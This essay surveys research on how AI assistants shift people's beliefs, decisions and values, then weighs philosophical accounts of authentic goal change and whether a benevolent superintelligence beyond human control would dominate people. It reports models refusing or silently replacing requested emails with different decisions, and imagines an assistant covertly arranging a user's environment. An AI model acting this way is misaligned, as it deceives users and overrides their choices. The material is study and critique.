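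When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it lost its lead and only tied with the coached debaters. Normally it sent 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The restrictions also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims were accurate. People could hardly tell when a partner was giving them false information.

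These results show that AI systems can change what people believe. The systems seem to have succeeded mainly by supplying more material than a person could type, whereas the assistant in the planning case relied on predicting one person's reactions. Unlike an ordinary assistant, the tested systems were also instructed to persuade.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21p and the canvassers by 7p. The result may not carry over to large donations or to persuaders whom people already know and trust, because the bonus was small and the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers.

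### Influence without an instruction to persuade

An assistant can also influence people while helping them write. Hundreds of millions of people now draft or refine text with AI, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which writing assistants that favoured one side of an issue changed both what people wrote and the attitudes they reported afterwards, often without their noticing. But in those experiments too, researchers had chosen which side the assistant favoured.

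Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, came closer to the planning case by removing any such bias from the AI's instructions. They asked 200 US adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner prefers to stay. Three quarters of the participants first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the AI to help people think, but not to recommend an action or argue for any value. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

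Everyone then filled in a standard values questionnaire, which separates "personal focus" (such as achievement, power and independence) from "social focus" (such as tradition, security and care for others). Compared with those who only read the summary, those who had talked to an AI moved towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. This is about a third to a half of a standard deviation, which psychologists would call a small to medium effect. People's opinions of the AI did not predict who moved.

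All three AI models, each from a different company, moved people in the same direction. In the previous section's simulation, nudges in one direction added up, but here the difference had almost disappeared after one more dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. The participants were advising strangers, so it is also unclear from this experiment how far people would move when deciding about their own lives.

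### Can users change direction?

An assistant can have an incentive to hold people to an old goal. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested whether assistants do something similar in practice when they have a long history with a user.

Yang had six AI models talk for ten rounds with a simulated executive about an employee whom the executive had removed. The executive then reversed course and asked for a suitable message, in most runs an email offering the job back. GPT-5.5 wrote the message in all 45 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only 4 of 45 and usually returned to discussing the decision instead. Without the earlier conversation, the five models that Yang tested wrote it every time. Of the 197 messages the models wrote, 71 contained changes that the executive had not requested, many of them apologies or conciliatory phrases. In another scenario, a founder decided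 during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Of 90 replies, 9 carried out that decision, 45 withheld the email, and 36 supplied an email that announced a pause or delay instead.

One could defend a model that asks questions first, because the executive gave no reason for the reversal and a good colleague might also want to know what had changed. It is harder to defend an email that announces a different decision without saying so.

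Yang tested what people do with such a message in an experiment with 360 US adults. Each managed an imaginary $10,000 investment and wrote a letter supporting it with help from an assistant whose replies Yang had scripted. The lead investor then pulled out money, and all the participants chose to withdraw theirs and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without mentioning the change.

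Forty-five of the 60 sent the wrong letter, seven sent a cancellation and eight sent nothing. When the assistant followed instructions, 53 of 60 people sent the cancellation. People who received the wrong letter were no more likely to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision or tried to change their mind. When the assistant objected openly, only 47% to 60% of people sent a letter, but everyone who did sent the one they had asked for.

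Of the 45 people who sent the wrong letter, 11 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel the investment and 34 said they now wanted to suspend it. The assistant can't be credited with all of those changes, because 43% of people whose assistant simply obeyed also went back to wanting a suspension, compared with 70% of people given the substituted letter. Yang asked about this only after people had sent the letter, so some may have read it and agreed, while others may have missed the change and adjusted their stated intention to fit what they had done. No real money was at stake, and participants could ask for changes but could not edit the letter themselves. The experiment does show that an assistant can redirect a delegated decision while the person feels that it only helped.

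### How long does the influence last?

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The people who had been asked to donate received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

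Changes in moral judgements lasted better in a much smaller experiment. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. A chatbot then tried to make them more lenient about acts they had rated harshly and stricter about acts they had rated mildly. The average harsh rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and the average mild rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Two weeks later the averages were 6.8 and 4.7. Ratings hardly changed for acts that participants had not discussed with this chatbot, and participants found it no more convincing than a neutral chatbot.

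Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again. This could look like persuasion, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out that explanation. The title also claims more than the experiment measured. People changed their ratings of particular acts, but someone can become more lenient about one manager's favouritism without valuing fairness any less. The chatbot also had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted the acts punished.

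Repeated conversations may have effects that a single one does not. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study carried out with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day over 28 days. When the conversations turned personal, people came to prefer AI more, and humans less, for talking about personal matters. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to a human or an AI, regardless of which they had asked for. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose one again, even if they had wanted a human. A preference about whom to confide in could affect how goals form, though it is not itself a basic goal. Friends might notice that someone's aims have drifted, but they have less chance to do so if that person confides in an assistant instead.

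Experiments have shown that AI systems can change people's beliefs, increase their donations and redirect decisions people delegate to them. No study has yet shown a lasting change in a person's basic goals. Psychologists find that people's broad values usually shift over years, and the follow-ups so far cover months at most, usually after a single conversation. Lasting change may be possible, since Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise, without AI, whose effect on people's reported values was still detectable four weeks later. To test whether AI can cause such change, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different assistants for a year or more and ask about their aims before, during and long after. This could show that the assistants had changed people's goals, but not whether the change was bad, since good advice also changes people's goals.

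## Which changes in a person's goals are the person's own?

Good advice and manipulation can both leave a person with a new goal that they sincerely approve of. Philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about what makes such a change legitimate, meaning the person's own rather than imposed on them.

A goal can be a person's own even if outside influences shaped it, since such influences shape everyone's goals. Autonomy is the capacity to govern oneself. According to *Autonomy, ethical* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it need only require that people can critically assess their desires, wherever these came from. The pharmacist's wish to look after her father can be her own even if it comes entirely from her upbringing.

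Approval after the change cannot be the standard either, because whatever changed the goal may also have produced the approval.

### One change with four possible causes

Suppose that the pharmacist chose drug research and has worked in it for five years. She then gives it up for the office job and says that she is glad. The change could have come about in several ways:

- **New evidence.** A large trial shows that the drugs she works on do not help patients. She reads it, talks to colleagues and no longer wants to continue.
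- **Slow habit.** Her grant runs out and she takes the office job to pay the rent, meaning to go back. After three years she no longer wants to.
- **An arranged environment.** The assistant predicts that she would be more satisfied in an office. For a year it helps her more with paperwork than with experiments, mentions research posts late, and introduces her to contented former scientists. Everything it tells her is true, but it never mentions the prediction.
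- **Direct alteration of the brain.** A hypothetical device weakens her interest in research and makes routine work attractive. Someone may have used it on her secretly, or she may have asked for it.

### Wanting to have the desire

Harry Frankfurt proposed the best-known test in 1971, as part of a theory of free will. Sider defines its terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to move you to act.

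Frankfurt illustrated the idea with drug addicts. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he does not want to act on, so his will is not free. Another addict has no preference about which desire wins. Frankfurt called him a "wanton". *Frankfurt's Theory*, a set of university teaching notes, explains that for Frankfurt, only beings with second-order volitions, or desires about which of their desires should win, count as persons. A third addict is glad of his addiction and would want it back if it faded.

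By this test, the pharmacist's desire for the office job is her own if she wants to want it. The test also explains why a compulsion feels foreign. If the device had drawn her to the office while she still wished to care about research, she would be like the unwilling addict, moved by a desire she doesn't want.

But a better device could change her second-order volitions as well, and then she would pass. Adding further levels does not help. *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* (Hyun 1999) argues that higher-order desires can themselves come from indoctrination. Frankfurt revised his account several times, appealing first to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to their being satisfied with their motives, in the sense of feeling no restlessness or resistance (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Personal Autonomy*). But a skilled manipulator would remove the restlessness.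 It is also not enough for all of a person's desires to fit together. *Autonomy and Personal History* (Christman 1991) observes that someone could manipulate an entire life coherently.

Frankfurt accepted that consequence. He wrote in 1975 that if a person identifies with the desires behind an action, the cause of that identification is irrelevant. This view has some merit, because nobody chose the origins of their deepest desires, and perhaps no goal would be anyone's own under a test that traced its causes back far enough. But it also means that changes made by the secret device can be as much the person's own as changes made in the clinical trial.

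### Accepting how the desire arose

Christman looks at the desire's history instead. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions, which for the pharmacist amount to these:

1. She did not resist the desire when she attended to how it was developing, or she would not have resisted if she had attended.
2. Her lack of resistance did not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
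3. Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

In the arranged environment, the pharmacist fails the first condition if she would have objected on learning why she heard about research posts so late. The change is then not her own, however much she likes the office job. A change made by the secret device fails in the same way. But Christman's conditions do not rule out any technique in itself. He argues that for any process someone says destroys autonomy, he can imagine a person who autonomously wants their choices to form that way. If the pharmacist asked for the device after clear-headed reflection, the change would be her own.

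Christman identified the hardest kind of case when he criticized Robert Young, who had held that a desire is a person's own if they still identify with it after learning where it came from. Christman replied that fierce enough conditioning could make the identification survive that discovery. His second condition is meant to exclude such conditioning, but a gentler method might satisfy it. Suppose the assistant has spent ten years showing the pharmacist true and appealing examples of people whose advisers quietly arranged their surroundings. When it then arranges hers, she examines the process calmly, reasons well and sees nothing to resist.

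A defender of Christman could reply that her attitude to such advisers must pass the test too. That is reasonable, but she would judge this attitude by earlier ones, and she formed the earliest as a child, before she could reflect at all. The defender could instead say that the ten years of examples inhibited her reflection. But she can think clearly, has true information and is free to disagree, so the defender would need to explain what counts as inhibiting reflection.

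It also matters when the pharmacist judges the change. Christman's 1991 conditions concern how she would have reacted while the desire was forming. He later asked whether a person who now reflected on a desire's history would feel alienated from it. The later version makes better sense of someone who resisted piano lessons as a child and is thankful for them as an adult. But it relies on the pharmacist's judgment after the change, when the assistant may already have shaped how she judges.

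### Ceasing to want what one cannot have

Slow habit raises a different worry, because nobody set out to change the pharmacist's mind. Jon Elster gave the standard account of such cases in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster says people form an adaptive preference when they stop wanting something because they cannot have it, without noticing that this is the reason. He contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what is possible.

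Elster also had to distinguish adaptation from learning, since both can make an old desire disappear. He suggested checking whether the desire returns when the option does. If a laboratory offered the pharmacist a post and she wanted to do research again, she had merely adapted to losing the opportunity. If she had learned in the meantime that she dislikes research, the offer would not revive her desire.

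On a related account by the philosopher Ben Colburn, a preference is faulty if its cause was concealed from the person who holds it. As *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) summarises his view, people who were unaware of the process that caused a preference cannot correctly understand why they have it. Learning and character planning are acceptable on this view, but manipulation and induced addiction are not.

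A patient manipulator could defeat the test of returning options by keeping the pharmacist out of research until her taste for office work was fixed, and then letting her back in. She would turn down the offer, so her change would look like learning. In the arranged environment, the manipulator need not remove any option, so there may be nothing for her to adapt to. Elster treated manipulation by others separately and did not intend his account to identify every imposed desire.

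It can also count too many changes as not the person's own. A surgeon injures his hand and gradually, without much thought, stops wanting to operate. He has adapted to a loss, but few people would conclude that his contentment isn't his own or that someone should restore his desire to operate.

### Where the tests agree and where they split

The table applies the three tests to the pharmacist's change. "Own" means the test gives no reason to regard the change as imposed.

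| Cause | Frankfurt | Christman | Elster |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Own | Own | Own, because she learned something |
| Slow habit | Own if she endorses it | Own if she would have let it happen | Adaptive if she could not go back and the wish would return with the chance |
| Arranged environment | Own | Imposed if she would have resisted on seeing how it worked | Own, unless the late notices put research out of reach |
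| Secret device | Own if it also changed her second-order volitions | Imposed if she would have resisted | No verdict, because no option disappeared |
| Device she asked for | Own | Own if she reflected clearly first | Own, as a form of character planning |

All three tests accept the change that came from evidence, but their agreement is less useful if the evidence reaches her through the assistant. If the assistant had chosen to show her the failed trial and leave out two successful ones, the first case would become the third. A person who relies on one system for most of what she reads may have few changes of mind that clearly belong in the first row.

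The tests give different results for the arranged environment, which is the case an assistant could most easily bring about. It requires no false statements or new technology. It could also work without any argument because, as Franklin and colleagues explain, people tend to prefer activities they find easier, and they often take up a new behaviour before they come to prefer it. If the assistant made the paperwork easy and left the experiments hard, it could change what she does and, later, what she wants.

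Christman's test counts the change as her own if she would not have resisted it on learning about the late notices. Two people whose assistants treated them identically could therefore get opposite verdicts. This is a strength of the test if autonomy depends on what each person is willing to accept, but a weakness for anyone who thinks that hidden steering wrongs people even when they do not mind.

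### Choosing without knowing who one will become

Christman's test assumes that a person who sees how a desire is forming can judge whether to let it continue. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) gives a reason to doubt this. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. Becoming a parent is the usual example. A person without children cannot fully know what being a parent would be like, and may rank sleep, work and risk quite differently after becoming one.

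Ordinary planning does not resolve this difficulty. *choosing for changing selves i*, a philosophy blog post, contrasts becoming a parent with deciding whether to take an umbrella. The umbrella decision depends on the chance of rain and how much you value staying dry, and the walk will not change that value. When a choice changes the chooser's values, it is unclear whether to decide by the current values or the later ones.

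Caring for her father could change the pharmacist in this way. She may resist the prospect beforehand out of ignorance, and if she approves of it afterwards, she does so because of values the experience gave her. A superintelligent assistant might accurately forecast that she would be glad, but she still wouldn't know what the life is like from the inside, or why her future gladness should outweigh what she cares about today. Paul suggests that people can choose such experiences based partly on whether they want to discover what the new life, and the new self, would be like. The pharmacist can act on that reason even if she can't predict the outcome, and nobody is manipulating her if she does.

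The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes weighing the values of past, present and future selves together, a compromise that Tomašev and colleagues cite. The pharmacist's figures from the earlier example show how an assistant could apply this. She originally rates a period of research at 5 and a period in the office at 1. After persuasion, she rates the office at 8. If her earlier and later selves count equally, the office averages 4.5 and research is better. If the earlier self gets only 40% of the weight, the office averages 5.2 and persuading her is the better choice, leaving aside the time it takes.

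Pettigrew's proposal is a guide for a person making their own choice. An assistant following it on that person's behalf could justify changing her by pointing to the enthusiasm of the later self that the change would create. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also objects that nobody knows how to set the weights, and that treating a life as a series of separate selves ignores the unity that makes it one person's life.

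### Legitimate change as a problem for AI design

These philosophers wrote about people, occasionally using imagined cases of brainwashing. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann (2023) applies the distinction to AI systems and argues that they can fail by causing illegitimate changes in people's values or by preventing legitimate ones. Her longer series of posts, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, rests the case on three premises: human values are malleable, some changes in them are problematic and others are not, and AI systems can increasingly affect how those values develop.

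Ammann judges a change by how it came about, not by whether the new values are better, because the change also alters the standard for "better". She compares three people who come to love jazz. The first suspects he is missing something and listens for weeks until he hears what he was missing. The second joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. The first directs the process and could stop it at any time, while the cult undermines the second's ability to do either. Ammann proposes this difference as the beginning of a criterion for legitimate change. The third, whose recommendation feed gradually turns him into a jazz enthusiast, falls between the other two, so legitimacy may come in degrees.

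The pharmacist in the arranged environment could also have stopped at any time, but she did not know there was anything to stop. The power to change course therefore protects people only if they know they are being influenced. Some legitimate changes also cannot be reversed. Parents cannot become childless again if they dislike who they are becoming, but if they freely chose to have a child, most people would still say that the resulting changes were their own.

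Franklin and colleagues call for a "preference science" to study how AI systems change what people want, and to separate permissible change from manipulation. They emphasise two kinds of preference that researchers could ask people about. Meta-preferences are about which preferences a person wants to have, much as in Frankfurt's account. Preference-change preferences are about how a person is willing to acquire preferences. The pharmacist might welcome an interest in office work but object to acquiring it through late notices.

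Many theories try to avoid asking which changes are a person's own by appealing to what the person would want after calm reflection with full information. Franklin and colleagues reply that this already takes a side, since some people think their true preferences emerge when they are emotional and caught up in events. Deciding which conditions reveal what someone really wants requires consulting their meta-preferences (their preferences about their own preferences), although a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one.

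*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also argues that informed preferences do not help when values change through drift, deliberate choice or a transformative experience. They work well when a person changes their mind by learning facts or reasoning better, because the later view is then better informed, but someone who has taken up a new way of life isn't necessarily better informed than before. In the pharmacist's case, the method can handle the failed trial but is little help with the three years of habit.

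The paper's alternative is an assistant that follows the ideal of its role. When options are hard to compare, it would help the person understand them without pretending to know which is best, and it would leave room for the person's values to grow through exploration, reflection or even drift. This rules out the deliberate steering in the arranged environment. The ideal helps less in the original planning case, where the assistant has no view about which life is better but still has to show one page first.

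### Why not hold people to their present values?

Designing an assistant to protect whatever its user values now may not be cautious, even if nobody can say which changes in values are legitimate. The formal models discussed earlier showed that this design can reward an assistant for obstructing a change of mind. Tomašev and colleagues (July 2026) add a philosophical objection, drawing on Paul and Pettigrew. They argue that an assistant that learns only from a person's history gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones, and may keep people from experiences that would help them grow.

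The cost could spread beyond individual users. In an extension of their model, institutions respond to the population's average values, so people who change slowly also slow the institutions down. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. If outside pressures alone would move social conditions at speed v, conditions actually move at

v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)),

where κ is the rate at which institutions follow people's values. As before, w is the rate of learning from experience, α the assistant's pull towards past values and λ its updating rate. With κ equal to w and no pull from assistants, society moves at half the outside speed. With a pull three times the updating rate, it moves at a fifth.

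Slower change in people's values is bad only if the values are changing for the better, and the model assumes that they are. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that holding people to older values might sometimes protect those people, for instance while human rights are being eroded. Their suggested remedy has the same weakness, because the assistant would reinforce the user's values less whenever they fitted current conditions badly, which requires some measure of fit. In a society that was becoming crueller, it would stop supporting a humane person's values just when they came under pressure.

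The case against freezing values is therefore a strong objection to making today's goals the permanent target, but it does not show that an assistant should help people keep up with whatever is changing around them.

### What an assistant could check

An assistant could still gather evidence for these tests. Before a large decision, it could ask the pharmacist which kinds of influence she accepts and record her answer, so that she gives it before she is influenced. It could also log what it showed her, what it left out and what effect it expected. If it later told her, "I mentioned research posts late because I thought you would be happier elsewhere", she could actually answer the question that Christman poses hypothetically.

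Other checks would compare outcomes. The assistant could tell the pharmacist about a new research post and see whether her old wish returned, as Elster's account suggests. A developer could vary the order of the opening pages across many users and measure how often the goal depended on that order. The pharmacist could also spend a few weeks without the assistant before committing. This pause might reveal a shallow influence, like the short-lived shift that Rahman and colleagues measured, but not a lasting change.

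An assistant that could predict her reactions could also predict how she would respond to each check. It might disclose its influence in the words least likely to upset her, or delay telling her until she was happily settled. Checks that someone else designs and carries out would be harder to steer, but even an honest assistant could not observe how she would have reacted to a process she never noticed. There is also no agreed threshold for how much foreseen influence is too much when everything the assistant tells her is true.

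The tests also leave open whether a person can make deference itself a goal of her own, though by Christman's conditions she can. The pharmacist might reflect carefully and decide that from now on the assistant should choose her goals and give her the desires to match. That decision would be hers, and the goals that followed would come from a process she had accepted, but she would no longer have any independent standpoint from which to reject one of them.

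## Would people be free under a benevolent superintelligence?

Suppose a benevolent superintelligence runs the hospitals, the banks and most of the economy, and a pharmacist decides to stay in her town and look after her father. Is she free if the system could have stopped her, for instance by eliminating her job or refusing her a mortgage, and leaves her alone only for as long as it thinks that best?

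### Nobody interferes, or nobody could

On one view, people under a benevolent superintelligence would be free because nobody would interfere with their choices. Isaiah Berlin, who gave this idea its best-known statement in 1958, called it negative liberty. Defenders of republican liberty, which is named after the Roman republic, would disagree, because people could do as they like only while the system permitted it. *Digital Domination* (2025) explains that these philosophers thought Berlin's scheme had overlooked this kind of unfreedom, which they usually call domination.

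The standard example in republican political theory is a slave with a kind master, who lets him work where he likes and marry whom he likes, and never punishes him. If freedom is only non-interference, it is hard to say what the slave lacks. Republicans say he lacks freedom, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and the slave could do nothing about it.

The philosopher Philip Pettit gave the modern definition in 1997. One party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

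1. It has the capacity to interfere.
2. It can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference would affect certain choices that the other party is in a position to make.

Interference includes more than force. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts it as interference to remove an option, replace it with a worse one (for instance, by attaching a penalty), misrepresent it through deceit or manipulation, or credibly threaten to do any of these.

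Power is "arbitrary" here if its use depends only on the holder's will, so that nothing forces the holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. It need not be used randomly or unreasonably. The kind master may think about his slave's interests every day, but nothing makes him do so. A democratic tax law interferes with everyone who pays, but it need not dominate them, provided they can contest it and vote out the people who passed it.

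The third condition concerns which choices are exposed. Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects the "basic liberties", the choices people need to live well in their society, such as where to live, whom to associate with and how to run their own affairs. The pharmacist's decision about her father is plainly one of these.

### Why Sparrow thinks friendliness is not enough

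In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that once computers got control, people would survive at their sufferance, and that with luck the computers might keep them as pets. Much later work has tried to improve the odds by making a future superintelligence "friendly", meaning that it stays sympathetic to people and serves their interests. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that success would still leave people unfree. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

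1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. If they should not want anything to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist, because it could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
4. So they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Most of Sparrow's paper defends the third premise. One might object that a friendly system would interfere only when doing so was good for people. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, because people are free under a power that serves their interests only if they could resist it.

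The system might instead ask people what they want and carry out their decisions, much as a civil service works for a parliament. Sparrow agrees that AI can be a useful tool in this way. But he holds that power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason". A government must justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and if it fails to convince them, they must be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that such a system could defeat any attempt to limit its power, which is why they want it to be friendly. If they are right, people could not make it keep consulting them.

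Sparrow admits that a system that could never want to harm anyone strains republican intuitions, but he does not think this possibility makes friendly AI compatible with freedom. The machine could still harm people if it wanted to, and domination depends on what a ruler can do, whatever the ruler's motives. To preserve freedom, its design would have to make it impossible for the machine to want to harm people. Sparrow doubts that people could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a thing with such limits would count as an agent. Fixing its motives would also fix its idea of what is good for people, which might then come to differ from their own.

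If a machine can never want to harm people, it is a weak objection that it could harm them if it wanted to. A republican needs to explain why the absence of that desire does not count as a check on the machine's power. The best explanation is probably that the people protected by this absence do not control what the machine wants. If one generation of engineers set its desires permanently, everyone born later would depend on how well those engineers had done the job, and could not correct their mistakes.

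Sparrow also borrows Pettit's "eyeball test", which holds that free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, even when some are much richer than others. Under a superintelligence, Sparrow argues, people would have reason to please the system, as dogs and cats please their owners to be fed. Even if they never felt afraid, they would know that they survived only because it let them. He concludes that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously has a strong reason to halt the research that might produce it. He allows that people might in some circumstances have to accept life as pets, but he sees that prospect as a threat.

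### Would the same argument count against God?

Luck replaces "a friendly superintelligence" with "God" and finds that each of Sparrow's reasons still applies. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, which implies that God is perfectly good. God's goodness would not give people control over what God did. God might consult them, but they could not remove God from power, and they could hardly look God in the eye as equals. Luck adds that a perfectly good God cannot have immoral desires, yet few people conclude that God is not an agent. Most people likewise cannot want to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

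So anyone who would like a perfectly good God to exist, whether or not they believe in one, has to reject one of the premises. A convinced republican can instead accept the result and say that a universe with an all-powerful ruler would be unfree. Luck has another example for readers with no view about God. Suppose a very advanced and benevolent alien civilisation could interfere with humanity but would do so only if that were right. It would be strange to wish that it did not exist.

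Luck rejects the first premise, that people should want to be free, at least if "free" means as free as possible. He compares two futures in which a friendly superintelligence helps people develop technologies that slowly corrupt them, despite its efforts, until they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. In the first future, the system cannot act against human interests, so humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, it can, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the system dominates people in it.

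Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, in which the dominating agent gives them as much freedom as possible but keeps the power to interfere when that is right. The agent would have to weigh the loss of freedom against the good of interfering, so it would not step in to prevent a small wrong. Luck compares this to parenting, citing the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that raising children without any domination would sacrifice more important things, such as adequate care and intimacy, so parents should dominate their children as little as they can. He does not claim that adults are like children or that building a friendly superintelligence would be good, nor is he confident that one would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

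The two futures show that unchecked power could sometimes prevent a catastrophe. Laws that citizens control can stop one person from attacking another, but they could not stop an attack that all the citizens wanted. But in Luck's example the system protects aliens from humanity, which does not show that a system should have the same power over decisions that mainly affect the person making them. The pharmacist's choice between research and her father threatens nobody's survival, so Luck would need a further argument to justify overruling her for her own good.

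Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in a two-page reply, *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, object that Luck's approach is highly problematic if people understand how the superintelligence works, and even more so if they do not. The second claim is easy to defend. Luck can stipulate that God is good, but people would have to find out whether a machine was, and if they did not understand it, they could not tell a rightful ruler from one that was only behaving well for the time being. The first claim is less obvious, since understanding a system should make it easier to check. But people who understood this one might also see that, unlike God's, its standard for a right reason to interfere came from training by a company with interests of its own.

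Luck can reply that he was only asking whether the best case would be bad. He compares building superintelligence to boarding a plane. If even the best outcome is a hijacking that everyone survives, nobody needs to know the odds before refusing to board. Luck has given some reason to think that the best outcome of building superintelligence is not that bad, but we would still need to know the odds before deciding to build it. Koutsakis and Giannakaki's doubts are relevant to those odds.

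### Is domination really about freedom?

Sparrow's argument depends on Pettit's account of freedom, which Niko Kolodny attacks in his book *The Pecking Order* (2023). In an article about the book, also titled *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2024) argues that much political feeling comes less from a concern for individual freedom than from unease about inequality between persons. On his view, slavery and caste are wrong because they place one person beneath another, which he calls subordination.

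Kolodny also argues that nobody could escape domination as Pettit defines it. Any group of your neighbours could together overpower you. If the mere possibility of interference counts as domination, they already dominate you, however friendly they are. A state that protected you from them would itself need a check, and whoever checked it could dominate you in turn.

Pettit replies by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you if it chooses, or merely possible *that* such an agent will come to exist. Only the first is domination. Your neighbours do not dominate you, because they are not an agent with a plan to attack you, although they might become one. An agent must also know about its power for that power to count. Pettit compares the people who check the state to drivers, who together keep to the rules of the road but have no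 joint plan by which they could attack cyclists. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, prefers the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke's reply. On her view, a mugger who happens to catch you alone in a park has only an opportunity to interfere. He dominates you if his power over you is built into society, as a man's power over a woman may be where sexist norms prevail.

These replies keep the idea of domination from applying to everyone all the time, but they don't refute Sparrow's argument. A superintelligence in control of the economy would be an existing agent that knew what it could do, and its power would be built into how society worked. The argument applies less clearly to many separate AI systems. By Pettit's test, the mere possibility of their combining against people would be a danger but not yet domination.

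But if Kolodny is right about what is wrong with slavery, Sparrow's complaint largely disappears. Kolodny holds that only individual natural persons can subordinate one another, so the pharmacist could not be a machine's inferior, though she might be the inferior of its owners. Pettit also points out that, on Kolodny's account, attitudes can undo subordination. His example is Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If subordination were the whole problem, it would be enough for Torvald to have entirely good will towards her and regret his power. A superintelligence that regretted its power might then be equally harmless. Pettit thinks Nora would still have a complaint, because she would depend on Torvald's will. Most people who have worked for a kind employer who could dismiss them at will would probably agree.

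Kolodny's alternative also has difficulties. Wilson (2024), reviewing Kolodny's *The Pecking Order*, notes that after 25 years of debate it is still hard to specify what social equality is.

### Does a power that people can switch off still dominate?

If people could really switch the system off, its power would not be arbitrary in the way the kind master's is. Sparrow assumes they could not when he argues against consultation, so his argument gives much less reason to object to a superintelligence that people can stop than to one that nobody can.

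An off switch gives people control only if they can use it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that shutdown must be technically possible, and that identifiable human institutions must also have the authority to order it and the abilities needed to use that authority. If people cannot understand what the system is doing, they may not know when to switch it off. They may also depend on it too much to do so. If hospitals and the food supply would fail within a day of a shutdown, the system can ignore the threat of one.

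People's freedom also depends on who can switch the superintelligence off. If only one company or president can, everyone else is subject to that company or president, either instead of the superintelligence or as well as it. If switching it off takes the cooperation of millions, they may never manage to act together. Pettit makes this point about despots in response to the sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie, who argued that people who keep a tyrant in power by paying taxes and obeying must also be able to stop. Pettit calls this a fallacy, because each person would stop only if they expected the others to, and they have no shared plan that gives them that expectation.

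Even a working switch gives the pharmacist little control over decisions that affect her. If the system closes her hospital, she cannot shut down the whole economy over it, and most people would not want her to. Pettit's standard for governments is more useful here. Citizens should share control equally enough that someone who loses out has good reason to think it was just tough luck and not the result of anyone's ill will towards her. To meet that standard, people would need ways to challenge particular decisions as well as a way to end the whole arrangement. A later section considers what these might be.

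### Powerful human institutions

The pharmacist's government can already tax her, imprison her and take her house. If Sparrow's argument implied that every institution with that much power was unacceptable, most people would conclude that the argument was flawed.

Pettit explains how a state could avoid that verdict. It must not be able to keep people inside its borders against their will. It needs laws and independent courts that stop it from picking on particular people, and elections, protest and legal challenge have to limit which laws it can impose on everyone. Few states do all this well, so many of them dominate their citizens to some degree. So do many employers. Sparrow accepts that the argument reaches this far. He even suspects that people who work on friendly AI neglect it because it would cast doubt on the power of the technology companies and wealthy donors who fund them. (This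 may explain the neglect, but it is not evidence for his conclusion.)

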